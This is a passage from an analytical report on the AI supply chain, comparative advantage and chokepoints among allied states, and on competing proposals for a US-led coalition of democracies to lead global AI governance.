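# AI partnerships between allies and the leadership of global AI governance

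## Who supplies what in AI, and what comparative advantage means

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that learn from data how to turn the inputs they receive into predictions, text, images, decisions or actions. No country makes the most advanced AI systems alone. American companies design most of the chips they run on, a Taiwanese company manufactures those chips on Dutch machines, and South Korea supplies most of the memory. Allied states therefore have a reason to combine what each does best. They also face the question of who should lead global AI governance, the setting of international rules for the technology.

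There is little agreement on that question. Some want the United States to lead a coalition of democracies. Others want it to sell American AI abroad and secure its supply chains through agreements with partners, but not pursue global rules. A third group wants the middle powers (states other than the United States and China with enough industry, market size or diplomatic weight to influence AI) to act together. Others want rules open to every state, usually through the United Nations, and some think no arrangement will last until the United States and China have agreed. All of these proposals depend on what each country supplies and what would happen if it stopped.

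### Frontier models and compute

Most of the argument concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform, or adapt to, a wide variety of tasks. A program that only reads X-rays is not general-purpose. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can drop off the frontier when a rival releases a better one. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) give Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok as examples. They estimate that the cost of being at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, it would be between 8 and 43 times as high after three years.

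Much of the money goes on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. During training, the chips adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the data. Similar chips then run the finished model for its users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022.

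### From minerals to chips

The AI supply chain starts with minerals. *Pax Silica*, a paper by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute on the US-led, non-binding AI supply chain partnership launched in December 2025, names nine countries where companies do most of the extracting and refining: Brazil, Chile, Peru, South Africa, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Canada, Norway, Australia and China. China has by far the strongest position, with 69% of the mining and almost 90% of the refining of rare earths, metals needed for high-performance magnets. Its share of refining matters more than its share of mining, because ore mined elsewhere often still has to go through a Chinese plant.

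Chipmaking then requires extremely pure materials. Japan leads in these materials and in some of the machinery. China is the largest source of raw silicon but depends on other countries to purify it for chipmaking. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) reports that Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon that China uses.

Designing an AI chip is a separate business from making one. The designer works out how to arrange billions of transistors, using software that comes mostly from American firms such as Synopsys and from Germany's Siemens, and sends the finished design to a manufacturer. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the American company Nvidia has at least 80% of the world market for AI chip design. Epoch AI estimates a lower share,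 a little over 60%, because it counts the computing capacity of all AI chips, including those that Google and Amazon design and largely use themselves. The gap hardly matters for which country supplies the designs, since all three companies are American.

Foundries are companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), while South Korea's Samsung took 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. Other figures for TSMC differ because they measure different markets. The United Nations panel gives it 80% or more of leading-edge production, which is the relevant figure for AI because AI processors belong to that part of the market. The market research firm IDC (2026) forecast a 44% share for the year,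 but its definition of the industry also includes companies that make chips of their own design. All three figures include TSMC's plants outside Taiwan, so Taiwan's own share of production is somewhat smaller.

TSMC in turn relies on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon discs. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML has at least 80% of the market for machines that produce and focus it. The Elcano Royal Institute calls this a near-monopoly.

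An AI processor also needs fast access to its data, which high-bandwidth memory provides through memory chips stacked and mounted close to the processor. The amount of this memory determines how much of a model the processor can hold before the work has to be spread over more chips. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts the second-quarter shares, which are rounded, at 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American company Micron. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Although the split between these two South Korean companies shifted considerably, their combined share rose only from 79% to 83%.

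The final step is cutting, packaging and testing the chips, which happens mostly in China, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore and Mexico. Vietnam's government wants to raise the country's share of this work from 1% to 8% within ten years. But TSMC does much of the most advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory. IDC reports that the company's capacity target for its main technique is 125,000 wafers a month.

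### From chips to finished models

Most organisations that use AI chips rent them from cloud companies, which own the data centres. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports a $168 billion cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, with Amazon holding 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle 4% and China's Alibaba 4%. Smaller American providers with at least 2% each, including SpaceX and Anthropic, bring the US total to about 74%.

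The location of the hardware shows a similar pattern. The United Nations panel estimates that in 2025, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% was in China. All other countries shared the remaining 10%, so America's allies together had less than China. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A data centre that Microsoft runs in Norway would count as Norwegian in the panel's figures and as American in Epoch's. Neither count can include secret clusters.

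Several states with no chip industry can supply the electricity that data centres need. Norway and Canada get most of their power from hydroelectricity, while the Gulf states have cheap energy and a great deal of money to invest. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, the United Arab Emirates contributes mainly cash from its sovereign wealth funds to the US-led supply-chain partnership. Britain supplies capital too, with $23.6 billion of venture investment in 2025, as much as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain combined. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) explains why such inputs can matter as much as chips. In its model of national AI growth, each input takes a different time to expand, so a country with plenty of processors can stall because it lacks the water or electricity to use them. A state that can connect a large data centre to the grid sooner than others therefore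 has something to offer. The model is qualitative and does not estimate how often such shortages stall growth.

Training skilled workers is also slow and expensive. India's strength is its pool of software engineers, one of the largest in the world. Many of them already work for foreign technology companies, either in India or after emigrating. That makes India more a supplier of labour to other countries' AI industries than a producer of frontier models.

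Those models come overwhelmingly from two countries. The United Nations panel cites figures showing that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", so the rest of the world's share of frontier models is probably smaller than the eighth it has here. Private companies made 91% of the notable models, so the national strengths in AI that governments talk of pooling mostly belong to firms.

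Britain contributes public testing through its AI Security Institute, one of the government bodies known as AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks. In July 2026 it worked with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to measure how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, the test used a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over. The leading American models got through an average of 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 averaged 17 and took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts. The two bodies published the results a week after the model's release. Few governments could have done this, because most, even in advanced economies, lack staff with the necessary skills.

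The European Union brings a market of about 450 million people under one set of rules. Its AI Act applies to any company that sells AI systems there, wherever the company has its headquarters. The rules are taking effect in stages. The transparency duties took effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. A large regulated market is not an input to production, but developers want access to it, so the conditions of entry can influence how they build and document their products everywhere.

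### Comparative advantage

Market shares show who supplies something now, but not who should supply it if several countries agree to divide the work. For that, economists use comparative advantage, an idea that goes back to David Ricardo's writing on trade in 1817. A country has a comparative advantage in supplying something if it gives up less of other things to do so than a partner would. The idea is easy to misread because a country can have a comparative advantage in a task even if its partner is better at it.

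Suppose two imaginary countries both want AI models and safety evaluations of them. In a year, Country A can produce 10 models or 20 evaluations, and Country B can produce 2 models or 10 evaluations. Each can also produce a proportional mix of the two. A is better at both, but it gives up half a model for each evaluation it produces, while B gives up only a fifth of a model. B therefore has the comparative advantage in evaluations. A has the comparative advantage in models, because it gives up 2 evaluations for each model, while B gives up 5.

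If each country splits its effort equally between the two tasks, together they make 15 evaluations. If B instead makes only evaluations, A can keep the total at 15 by making 5, which takes a quarter of its year and leaves three quarters for models.

| | Each splits its effort equally | B specialises in evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5 models, 10 evaluations | 7.5 models, 5 evaluations |
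| Country B | 1 model, 5 evaluations | 0 models, 10 evaluations |
| Together | 6 models, 15 evaluations | 7.5 models, 15 evaluations |

The pair ends up with an average of one and a half more models a year without giving anything up, working harder or inventing anything.

The two countries settle how to divide the gain by bargaining. If B gives A 5 of its evaluations, each country has as many evaluations as it had before. A is better off if it gives B fewer than 2.5 models in return, and B is better off if it receives more than 1. If A gives 1.75 models, each country gains 0.75 of a model. Both would also gain at any other number between 1 and 2.5.

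The example assumes that effort can move from one task to the other without loss, and that each unit of output takes the same effort however much a country produces. A also has to trust B's evaluations as it would its own, because the gain would vanish if A had to repeat them all. Finally, B's testers need access to A's models, which is a demanding condition in practice. The United Nations panel notes that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

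It is also hard to say which countries have a comparative advantage in what, because nobody publishes figures on what countries give up to produce each thing. Britain has a plausible case for specialising in testing, because so little of the world's compute is outside the United States and China that British engineers who test models are probably not giving up the chance to train many frontier models. Even if the United States were better at testing in every respect, it could still benefit from leaving some of it to Britain. In Norway, power that goes to a data centre cannot go to an aluminium smelter, so whether the country has a comparative advantage in hosting data centres depends on what the smelter would have earned.

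Government policy can also change these costs. The Elcano Royal Institute attributes China's dominance in refining to decades of industrial policy and heavy state investment. Liu gives the smaller, more recent example of the British government's investment in Isomorphic Labs, which the government hopes will build a national strength in AI for drug design. So an ally that accepts a narrow role because it is efficient today may be passing up an industry it could have learned to run. But a country that tries to do everything bears the costs in the table's inefficient column every year.

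### Why a chokepoint is different

A chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can stop others' production. Chokepoints and comparative advantage give a country different things, though people often treat them as the same asset and some companies' products are both.

If A and B in the example stop trading, each goes back to splitting its effort, and together they lose the 1.5 extra models. That loss is the most either can threaten the other with, as long as each has kept the skills to do the other's task. The threat is larger if A's models depend on a component that only B can make. If B withholds it, A loses all 7.5 of its models rather than its share of the extra 1.5, even if the component is cheap and takes B an afternoon to make. The power of a chokepoint therefore depends on how long the buyer would need to find or build a substitute and how much it would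 lose in the meantime, whereas the gain from specialising depends on the difference in costs between the partners.

A high market share is therefore only a first clue to a chokepoint. The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region has over 65% of the world market, and they cannot all be equally dangerous. ASML's machines and TSMC's leading-edge production come close to pure chokepoints. Rare-earth refining is another strong candidate, because the institute expects some dependence on China to last at least a decade even if other countries build their own plants. South Korea's position in high-bandwidth memory is slightly weaker than one would expect from its 83% share, because an American company makes the rest and could expand, though not quickly.

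Norwegian electricity, Indian engineering and British testing may be valuable to a partnership without being chokepoints. Developers can build data centres where other power is available. India's millions of engineers work for their own employers, so no ministry can easily withhold their labour. A developer that loses access to British testers can still release its model unless a law forbids it. The EU has a different kind of leverage because it can turn sellers away from its market, but a seller that cares more about other markets can choose not to enter.

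A country can weaken a chokepoint by using it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded, as Liu recounts, by building up domestic producers to reduce its dependence on Japan. The gains from specialisation, by contrast, grow as long as both sides expect the trade to continue. A government that wants both bargaining power and these gains faces a tension, because each threat to cut supply gives its partners a reason to specialise less. The same tension is present in any alliance that divides up the work.

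### Kinds of agreement

States can put such a division of labour, or a set of rules, into several legal and diplomatic forms, which differ partly in who takes part. A bilateral arrangement has two parties, like the British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 together. A minilateral arrangement has a few states that cooperate on one matter without opening membership to all. A multilateral arrangement is in principle open to every state, or at least to a very broad range of them. The clearest example is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, at which the United Nations brought together its 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026.

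The American-led supply-chain partnership and the World AI Cooperation Organization are similar in size, but their membership numbers don't show how they differ. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 signatories to the partnership after its June summit. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation, an intergovernmental body that China proposes to base in Shanghai. The United States chooses its partners for what they can add to a supply chain, while China presents its organisation as a step in multilateral cooperation.

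Commitments also differ in legal force. A state or company that breaks a binding commitment is open to a legal claim or a penalty. States usually bind themselves to one another by treaty, and many treaties take effect only after national ratification. A non-binding commitment is a public promise, and breaking it damages reputation and goodwill. The declaration behind the American partnership and the Hiroshima Process are both non-binding. The Hiroshima Process is a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 group of large democracies began in 2023, and it asks companies to report voluntarily on what they do.

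Domestic law can bind foreigners without any agreement between governments. The AI Act, for example, imposes legal duties on companies that sell in the EU. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order instead lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Binding law can also accompany a non-binding text. The Elcano Royal Institute points out that the American supply-chain declaration neither creates nor removes any policy instrument. Existing export controls (legal limits on sending goods, technology or access to foreign countries or persons) remain in force whatever the declaration's signatories promise one another.

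States can agree on norms, standards and institutions. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, for instance that a developer should test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A standard turns such an expectation into a specification that somebody can check, covering which tests to run, under what conditions, and what to report. Most technical standards are voluntary until a law or a contract refers to them. An institution is a standing body with staff, a budget and procedures, such as an AI safety institute or the UN's scientific panel. It can keep a standard up to date and, if its members allow it, find out who is meeting it. States can have any one of these without the others. Many governments already accept the norm that developers should test frontier models, but they have no common standard for the tests, and in most places they can inspect a company's models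 only if the company consents.

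## The case for a US-led coalition of democracies

Supporters of a US-led coalition want democracies to combine their strengths in AI to stay ahead of China, and to write rules that other countries will eventually accept. They disagree about what the coalition should be. Early plans mostly listed joint projects. Later ones look more like a club with conditions of entry, and one would have the allies build frontier models together.

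### From joint projects to a standing coalition

*Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk et al., 2020) was an early plan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It was a response to China and Russia's exports of surveillance and censorship tools. By one estimate, more than 100 countries were buying the equipment, training on it or copying the methods. Imbrie and colleagues argued that the United States could offer a better alternative if it worked with allies that had data, engineers and chip companies of their own.

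Their strategy was to defend against authoritarian uses of technology, network with like-minded countries to pool resources, and project influence by spreading safe and reliable AI. They split the strategy into ten initiatives and named the six best partners for each, judging allies by what they could contribute and how closely their interests and values matched America's.

| Part | Initiative | Best partners |
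|---|---|---|
| Defend | Prevent transfers of sensitive technical information | Germany, UK, Japan, Canada, France, Australia |
| Defend | Coordinate the screening of investments | UK, Germany, Netherlands, France, Italy, Japan |
| Defend | Use export controls at hardware chokepoints | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore, Netherlands |
| Network | Share non-sensitive government data | UK, Germany, Japan, France, Netherlands, New Zealand |
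| Network | Invest in machine learning that protects privacy | Canada, India, Germany, Australia, Japan, UK |
| Network | Make military systems work together | Canada, Australia, UK, Germany, Italy, Japan |
| Network | Fund joint research | Japan, Germany, South Korea, France, UK, Netherlands |
| Network | Train and exchange AI specialists | India, UK, Germany, France, Canada, South Korea |
| Project | Shape global norms and standards | Canada, UK, Ireland, Australia, Singapore, Japan |
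| Project | Build digital infrastructure in emerging markets | Germany, Japan, France, UK, Ireland, Canada |

Japan and Britain appear on nine of the ten lists and Taiwan on just one. Only Japan and Singapore are on both the list for hardware chokepoints and the list for norms and standards. This small overlap is a problem for later versions of the argument, in which control of the hardware would give the coalition influence over the rules.

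Imbrie and colleagues also saw a trade-off in alliances, which add to American power but require the United States to compromise with its allies and rely on them. Countries can also use shared networks to coerce each other. The United States used SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments, to strengthen sanctions on Iran, and China began to explore alternatives.

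The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US president and Congress, proposed a more permanent structure in 2021. *A Favorable International Technology Order*, the fifteenth chapter of its final report, called for an Emerging Technology Coalition whose members would align their policies in seven areas: technical standards, joint research, human rights, data sharing, the protection of innovation (including export controls), the training of specialists, and a foreign aid programme to give countries an alternative to Chinese digital infrastructure. The United States would also host a multilateral research institute and pay its start-up costs. The commission also complained that nobody at the State Department was clearly in charge of technology, so allies often did not know whom to call.

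### The bargain behind a club

Both of these plans use export controls to hold back rivals. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would also use them to maintain an agreement on safety. It is modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to propose sharing the benefits and limiting the dangers.

Members would first regulate frontier AI at home. Before a developer released a model, evaluators would test it for dangerous capabilities. If the model did not add meaningfully to large-scale risks, the agreement would not restrict it. Otherwise, rules would determine whether the developer could release it and with what safeguards. Governments would identify these developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.

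A state without a frontier AI developer gets little in return for accepting the burden of regulation. The states that profit most from AI would therefore owe the others a share of the benefits. This could be subsidised access to models, computing capacity to run them, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to help design the package from the start, since some countries in the Global South feel that similar nuclear programmes delivered less than was promised.

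The agreement would not work if a state outside it could build dangerous models without any rules. Members would therefore also keep high-risk models, and the chips needed to make them, away from non-members, using export controls, protection against the theft of model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and perhaps mechanisms inside the chips. These restrictions would also make membership valuable, because only members would have access to frontier hardware and software, and a state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of that access.

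A central organisation would publish the standards, and members would write them into their own laws. O'Keefe does not expect states to let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. To catch cheating, the scheme would combine inspections by the organisation, members' reviews of each other, and the intelligence and law enforcement work of the most powerful states.

O'Keefe acknowledges several problems with the scheme. Nobody knows whether such checks can work at an acceptable cost. Governments may be lenient with their national champions, and even more lenient with their own AI projects. If China builds an independent chip industry, the scheme would be much weaker unless China were a member. A state might also collect its share of chips and models and then leave. Giving states access to models in another member's data centre would avoid this last problem, because the owner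 could cut off access, but that power would also make the recipient dependent on the owner.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar club in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, work together against terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI, and align policies such as drug approval so that AI's benefits spread faster. They would also help one another cope with job losses. Membership would begin with closely aligned democracies and extend to any country prepared to meet the standards, ideally the whole world. Amodei would encourage countries to join by steadily increasing both the benefits of membership and the drawbacks of staying out.

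The two proposals differ in their conditions of entry. O'Keefe's agreement would admit most states that abide by its three commitments, and he does not settle whether members must be democracies. Amodei would also require members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it, which an authoritarian government might refuse to do even if it readily accepted safety tests for its companies.

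### Building frontier models together

Both clubs would leave the development of frontier models mostly to private companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (the initials stand for the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty), Belfield (2024) considered a much closer arrangement, in which the US government, allied governments and leading Western companies would jointly pay for the largest training runs. The main reason is cost. Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier run could need tens of millions of chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment, which would be a risky investment even for the richest companies.

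Belfield ranked an allied project against a purely private one and a purely American government one on seven properties. The allied project came first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse, and avoiding a hostile race. It came second on security, because a national project could control its staff more strictly, and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's judgements, but the reasoning is clear enough. Several governments would have to hear the evidence before a risky decision, and an adversary would have less reason to fear a surprise attack because the project could hardly hide its plans from its own members.

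The allies would have less power than the word "joint" suggests. Belfield thinks the US government would make the decisions and the other participants would have a right only to notice or consultation. The data centres would be in the United States, though the allies would keep the option to leave. The closest precedent is the programme to develop the F-35 fighter, where a country's financial tier affected how much technology it received and when it got its aircraft. That programme also became notorious for delays and overspending.

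To give allies an alternative, Belfield also sketches a project without the United States. It would use chip suppliers in the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers from Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. A European proposal to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years could be its core. Belfield calls this very much second best, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence against China. The plan also lacks a replacement for the American companies that design most of the world's AI chips. It is more useful as a bargaining threat, since allies that withheld their inputs would at least slow an American project.

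### The companies' proposals in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were making the case themselves. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, describes two versions of 2028, the year by which the company expects AI to match "a country of geniuses in a data center". In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. When an American company releases a model with major new abilities, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set rules. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies sell cheaper, good-enough systems around the world, and the Chinese state uses AI for repression and cyberattacks.

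To reach the first scenario, the paper recommends that governments close the gaps in export controls, promote American AI abroad, and stop Chinese developers from harvesting the outputs of American models to train their own, a practice known as distillation. These policies would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors. That is a reason to look for independent evidence on points such as how much Chinese companies have benefited from distillation, though it does not make the argument wrong.

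The heads of several AI companies presented proposals to political leaders on 17 June, at a lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, citing what unnamed people with knowledge of the discussions told CNBC, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed cooperation on structured access to frontier models (access under agreed conditions) and a trade in chips and critical components that excluded China. Five days earlier, a US export order had led Anthropic to take its newest models offline. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted "a U.S.-led standards body" working closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of what models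 can do.

These proposals differ more than the talk of one coalition suggests. Amodei's proposal needs a trade barrier, which a standards body does not. Altman's forum was meant to produce "globally accepted" standards, which in principle could involve China. His colleague Chris Lehane described it more narrowly, as a place for democratic countries to work together under American leadership. In Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), Lehane also presents standards as a way for countries to secure continued access to frontier models. This resembles O'Keefe's exchange of access for compliance, but without the promise to share the benefits. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead, but the lunch produced no binding commitments.

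### Military cooperation

Amodei's coalition would also be a defensive alliance. Its members would jointly secure enough AI-based cyberdefences, drones and classified computing capacity, and would share intelligence collected with the help of AI. To do this, their forces need to be interoperable, which means they understand one another's systems, procedures and people well enough to operate together.

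*Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) found that the US Department of Defense already had many of the necessary agreements, and that testing was the most neglected use for them. A test shows how a machine learning system performs under the test's conditions, but it may not predict how the system will perform on an unfamiliar battlefield. Existing US agreements with eleven countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Australia, let each side pay to use the other's test facilities. An American system that also performs predictably at an allied site is probably more reliable, and the ally has seen the evidence for itself.

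Paying per test is also quicker to arrange than building a joint facility, which would require several parliaments to agree on a budget. Staff can work at each other's sites and develop common testing standards. Data is harder to share because it is often sensitive, so Stanley-Lockman suggests using the test agreements to find out what allies are willing to exchange. Allies' policies also have to match. If two armies' decision aids rest on different legal assumptions, one army may be unable to use the other's system even when the software is compatible.

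Stanley-Lockman also warned that allies were spending less than the United States on digital technology and falling further behind. Another of Stanley-Lockman's concerns was that Asian partners were under-represented. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which supply much of the hardware, were not among the eleven countries with test agreements in 2021.

### Can the allies keep a lead?

The case for the coalition depends on four claims: the allies can keep a lead in AI because they hold the key inputs, the lead gives them time, they can use that time to set rules, and other countries will accept those rules.

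The evidence on inputs is strong. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's main AI chip company, is expected to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another analysis estimated that if the United States tightened its export controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Chhabra (2025), a co-author of *Agile Alliances* who now works for Anthropic, told the US Senate that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor in China's progress that governments could control.

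If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, an 11-fold advantage equals about two years of growth. If models improve in step with compute, that matches the top of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for.

So far they have not. The United States had five times China's share of the largest known supercomputers in 2025, which by the same arithmetic equals a lead of about 16 months, but Anthropic described the lead of American models in May 2026 only as "at least several months". In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described as quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap was wider in the British and American cyberattack test, where the leading American models got much further. The size of the lead therefore depends a good deal on the measure used.

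Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies getting around the controls. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Together with distillation, such workarounds could well make the gap in models smaller than the gap in chips. But Chinese engineers are also very good. Nobody has shown how much of their progress would disappear if every loophole closed, so a lead of 12 to 24 months is better read as a target than as a forecast.

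The coalition's lead in AI would be an American lead, since American companies own the frontier models, even though allies make much of the hardware. Whether the other members shared in the advantage would depend on the terms on which they could use those models.

### How soon would a lead matter?

Two weeks after Anthropic published its paper, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes seven of the paper's assumptions, the most important of which concern timing. Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, whereas the new paper is about 2028, and suggests that the predicted date keeps moving back. This isn't his strongest point, because Anthropic expects such systems to have arrived by 2028, which is consistent with an arrival in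 2027.

Ding's argument about adoption is much stronger. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Ding studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they took decades to spread through economies. Electricity changed armies gradually, and more through communications, transport and logistics than through spectacular weapons. He expects AI to meet similar obstacles even if it helps to build itself. When three engineers at OpenAI built a product entirely from AI-written code, they had to reorganise their work and for a while spent every Friday cleaning up the code. An army or a whole economy would need far more reorganising.

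If an AI lead takes ten years to turn into national power, being a year or two ahead in 2028 matters much less. The drawbacks of export controls also matter more, because China has longer to build its own advanced chips and move its supply chains out of reach of future controls. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began and has still not caught up, which is a fair answer for the next few years but a weaker one over the next fifteen.

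Ding also doubts that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good as American ones, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He rejects the choice between a democratic AI world and an authoritarian one. The American company Perplexity already offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so the two countries' technologies are less separate than the scenarios imply.

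The best reply, made in a reader's comment below the article, is that Ding hardly considers that AI might improve enormously in a short time. Events since then have supported this reply. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reported in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. This does not refute Ding's historical argument, because a defence ministry does not automatically adopt AI faster when models improve faster. The reply is most convincing for cyberattacks, where a small expert team can use a model without reorganising anything. The makers of the Firefox browser used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to help them fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A hostile intelligence agency could have used the same model to look for bugs to exploit. A short lead may therefore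 matter immediately in cybersecurity but take longer to matter in most of the economy and the armed forces.

### Would a lead buy time for safety?

According to Anthropic, developers in a close race are more likely to release models without proper testing, and governments are more reluctant to regulate them. The worry is reasonable, but a lead over China removes only part of the pressure, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can still lose customers to one another.

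In his September essay, Amodei proposes that each company give independent evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would need government help because of legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent that time making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He did not think so in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their failures.

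Slowing down uses up a lead. If American companies are 18 months ahead and delay their work by a year while Chinese companies carry on as before, their lead shrinks to six months, close to the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic wants to avoid. In the first scenario for 2028 the lead keeps growing, but that can happen alongside an American slowdown only if China slows down too. Amodei wants export controls and diplomacy together to bring about the Chinese slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summarises the third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Ding expects the two to conflict, because tighter chip controls make cooperation harder, especially if an agreement is to be verified through mechanisms in the chips themselves.

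Ding is also unconvinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites a mathematical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues. In the model, when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams increases the danger at low levels of capability and reduces it at high ones. This is only indirect evidence, because the model varies the number of teams rather than the size of the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether the United States would still control AI that had become powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, minerals and alliances.

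### Would the time produce rules that others accept?

Democracies have led in AI for years without adopting common binding rules, so a lack of time does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In 2020, *Agile Alliances* recommended that the United States lead its allies in setting standards for testing AI. The G7 later produced principles and a voluntary code, but six years after the recommendation, Hassabis was still calling for a body to write testing standards.

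Amodei's explanation is that the dangers used to be too vague, so a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real risks, whereas governments saw a concrete one in Mythos Preview. This has some merit, since the Trump administration, long in favour of a hands-off approach, has introduced voluntary safety testing for the biggest developers, and President Trump said after the lunch in Évian that AI "could be bad" and needed care. But voluntary testing at home is a weak basis for asking other countries to accept binding rules. The Next Web also notes that France and the EU have been regulating AI in ways that do not assume American leadership. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would have to help enforce the rules by withholding hardware, but CSET's researchers did not count any of them among the best partners for writing rules.

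Countries outside the coalition would have reason to comply both to gain the benefits of joining and to avoid the losses of staying out. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) argues that neither incentive gives a closed group the verification or the legitimacy it needs. Verification, or checking that states follow the rules, requires access to the places where the risks are, including some in countries the coalition does not trust. Legitimacy requires that those who must obey the rules have some part in making them. Ryan observes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits. Amodei would let them join if they met the standards, but only after others had written those standards. O'Keefe's version is better on this point because it includes the recipients from the start.

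Ryan's objection matters more for some rules than for others. A coalition doesn't need a country's consent to stop selling it chips, but it generally needs the government's cooperation to inspect the country's data centres or test its models before release. The threat to withhold chips can secure that cooperation only as long as the country has no other supplier.

American policy has so far put more effort into making it harder for countries to stay out. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a leaked State Department letter in August warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. The American initiative was Pax Silica, the non-binding supply-chain partnership, so choosing the American side would not have committed a government to any rules for frontier models.

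## The case for American exports and supply-chain agreements without global rules

The Trump administration also wants the United States to lead in AI, but through trade. Its officials expect American influence to grow as other countries build on American chips, cloud services and models, and they think global regulation would hold the technology back. They have pursued this through the Pax Silica supply-chain agreement, a programme to export complete AI systems, and several bilateral technology deals, none of which sets rules for frontier models.

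### Influence through use

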